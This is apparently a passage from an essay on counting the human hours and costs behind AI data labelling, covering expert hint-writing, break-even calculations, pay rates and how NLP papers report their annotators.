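Researchers can record setup time without much trouble, although they rarely log their hours and might invent numbers if required to report them. *Memento No More* (2025), which describes a way of coaching AI agents with written hints, breaks an expert's work on each hint into steps, beginning with five minutes to read a failed attempt and find the mistake. The total is about 19 minutes per hint, or 7.6 hours for the 24 hints on one benchmark and 10.1 hours for the 32 on another. These figures assume that the expert already knows the subject.

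When no log exists, an honest estimate is still useful if readers know it is an estimate. Gui recommends labelling assumed hours as assumed and testing whether the conclusion holds at high and low values. Lee and colleagues' saving on 92,000 labels holds for up to 578 hours of prompt work, so a researcher's recollection of "two or three weeks" would have been precise enough. Canale adds that missing records, such as a supplier's hours, should be treated as missing and never as zero. The $0.67 that a labelling service charges already includes the worker's time, so adding those hours to the bill would count them twice.

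A more serious objection is that one person's hour can't stand in for another's. The three annotators for *MedFabric* (2026), a test of whether models can spot invented details in medical text, had biomedical training and earned $50 an hour. If people with that training and pay made comparisons that took 419 seconds each, a label would cost $5.82, nearly nine times Lee and colleagues' figure. With the other assumptions unchanged, the break-even would fall to about 4,200 labels and AI labelling would be 16 times cheaper at 92,000. (The break-even can't fall below 3,500, however expensive experts become, because the AI side has to buy 3,500 selection labels from the same experts.)

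That is a strong case for automating expert work only if the model's labels are as good as the experts'. Lee and colleagues say that carefully trained human experts should remain the gold standard in medicine, law and employment. A sum of money also hides how scarce specialists are. A project that needs 30 hours from a specialist can't replace them with 200 hours from crowdworkers, even if the cost is the same. The account should therefore list hours by role and convert them to money in a separate step, at stated rates. Gui's test also helps here, because a conclusion that reverses within the plausible range of pay depends on the assumed pay rates.

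It is also hard to say where a project begins. A researcher may have the decisive idea in the shower, after years of work on something else. Gui would count effort if it differs between the systems under comparison and if someone could in principle produce a record of it, such as an invoice or a time log. This excludes the idea in the shower and the years of experience. It includes work on abandoned prompts, which is the effort most likely to go unreported because researchers rarely write up prompts that didn't work. If nobody timed that work, the number of versions tried is a reasonable substitute, and most experiment software stores it automatically.

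Reporting human effort also takes work. Gui thinks the added work is small for teams that already keep records of their runs, but warns that any fixed requirement is hardest on teams with the smallest projects. That is a good reason to keep the account to one table and accept rough amounts. Every figure needed for the table on Lee and colleagues' experiment was already in their paper or its appendices.

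### What papers report now

Standards for reporting annotation work already exist. In 2022, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing, introduced its Responsible NLP Checklist, which prompts authors to reflect on their data, annotation and ethics. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined how well papers describe their annotators. It used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025.

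| Detail | Share of tasks that report it |
|---|---|
| How annotators were recruited | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items annotated | 86.0% |
| Annotation guidelines | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

Authors usually report how much people labelled but leave out the setup. The true reporting rates are probably lower, because the search selected papers that mention annotation in their titles or abstracts.

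The checklist had no obvious effect. Reporting improved steadily from 2018 to 2021, rose slightly in 2022 and then improved more slowly. Kunilovskaya and colleagues suggest that the checklist may have formalized habits that were already spreading, and another large conference, NeurIPS, had introduced a similar checklist a year earlier. They had no comparison group, so they can't tell what would have happened without the checklist. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a new form will fix the problem.

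Papers that use people to evaluate models leave out recruitment, pay, training and quality control more often than papers that use people to build datasets, and this gap lasted throughout the period. This is unfortunate for research on AI feedback, where human evaluation is often the largest remaining human input and the main evidence that a method works.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend reporting at least the following for every annotation task: how the annotators were recruited and paid, how many there were, how many items they labelled, how many people labelled each item, the annotators' training, expertise and language skills, the quality control, and the guidelines. They want similar standards for AI annotators, covering the exact model, the prompts, the settings and how the researchers validated the labels. Together, the two lists would provide much of an account of human input,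 but not the hours, the rejected prompts or the comparison with the baseline.

Their own project is a small test of the cost model. They labelled 72 tasks by hand and settled disagreements by discussion, which they estimate took about €6,300 of staff time, or €87.50 per task. They used these labels to choose the best of six language models, which then processed the 2,667 tasks for €8,300, or €3.11 each. The model was 28 times cheaper per task. If the hand labelling is counted as setup, the model was 16 times cheaper and broke even at 75 tasks, three more than they had labelled by hand. Neither sum seems to include writing the model's instructions, so the real break-even was probably somewhat later.
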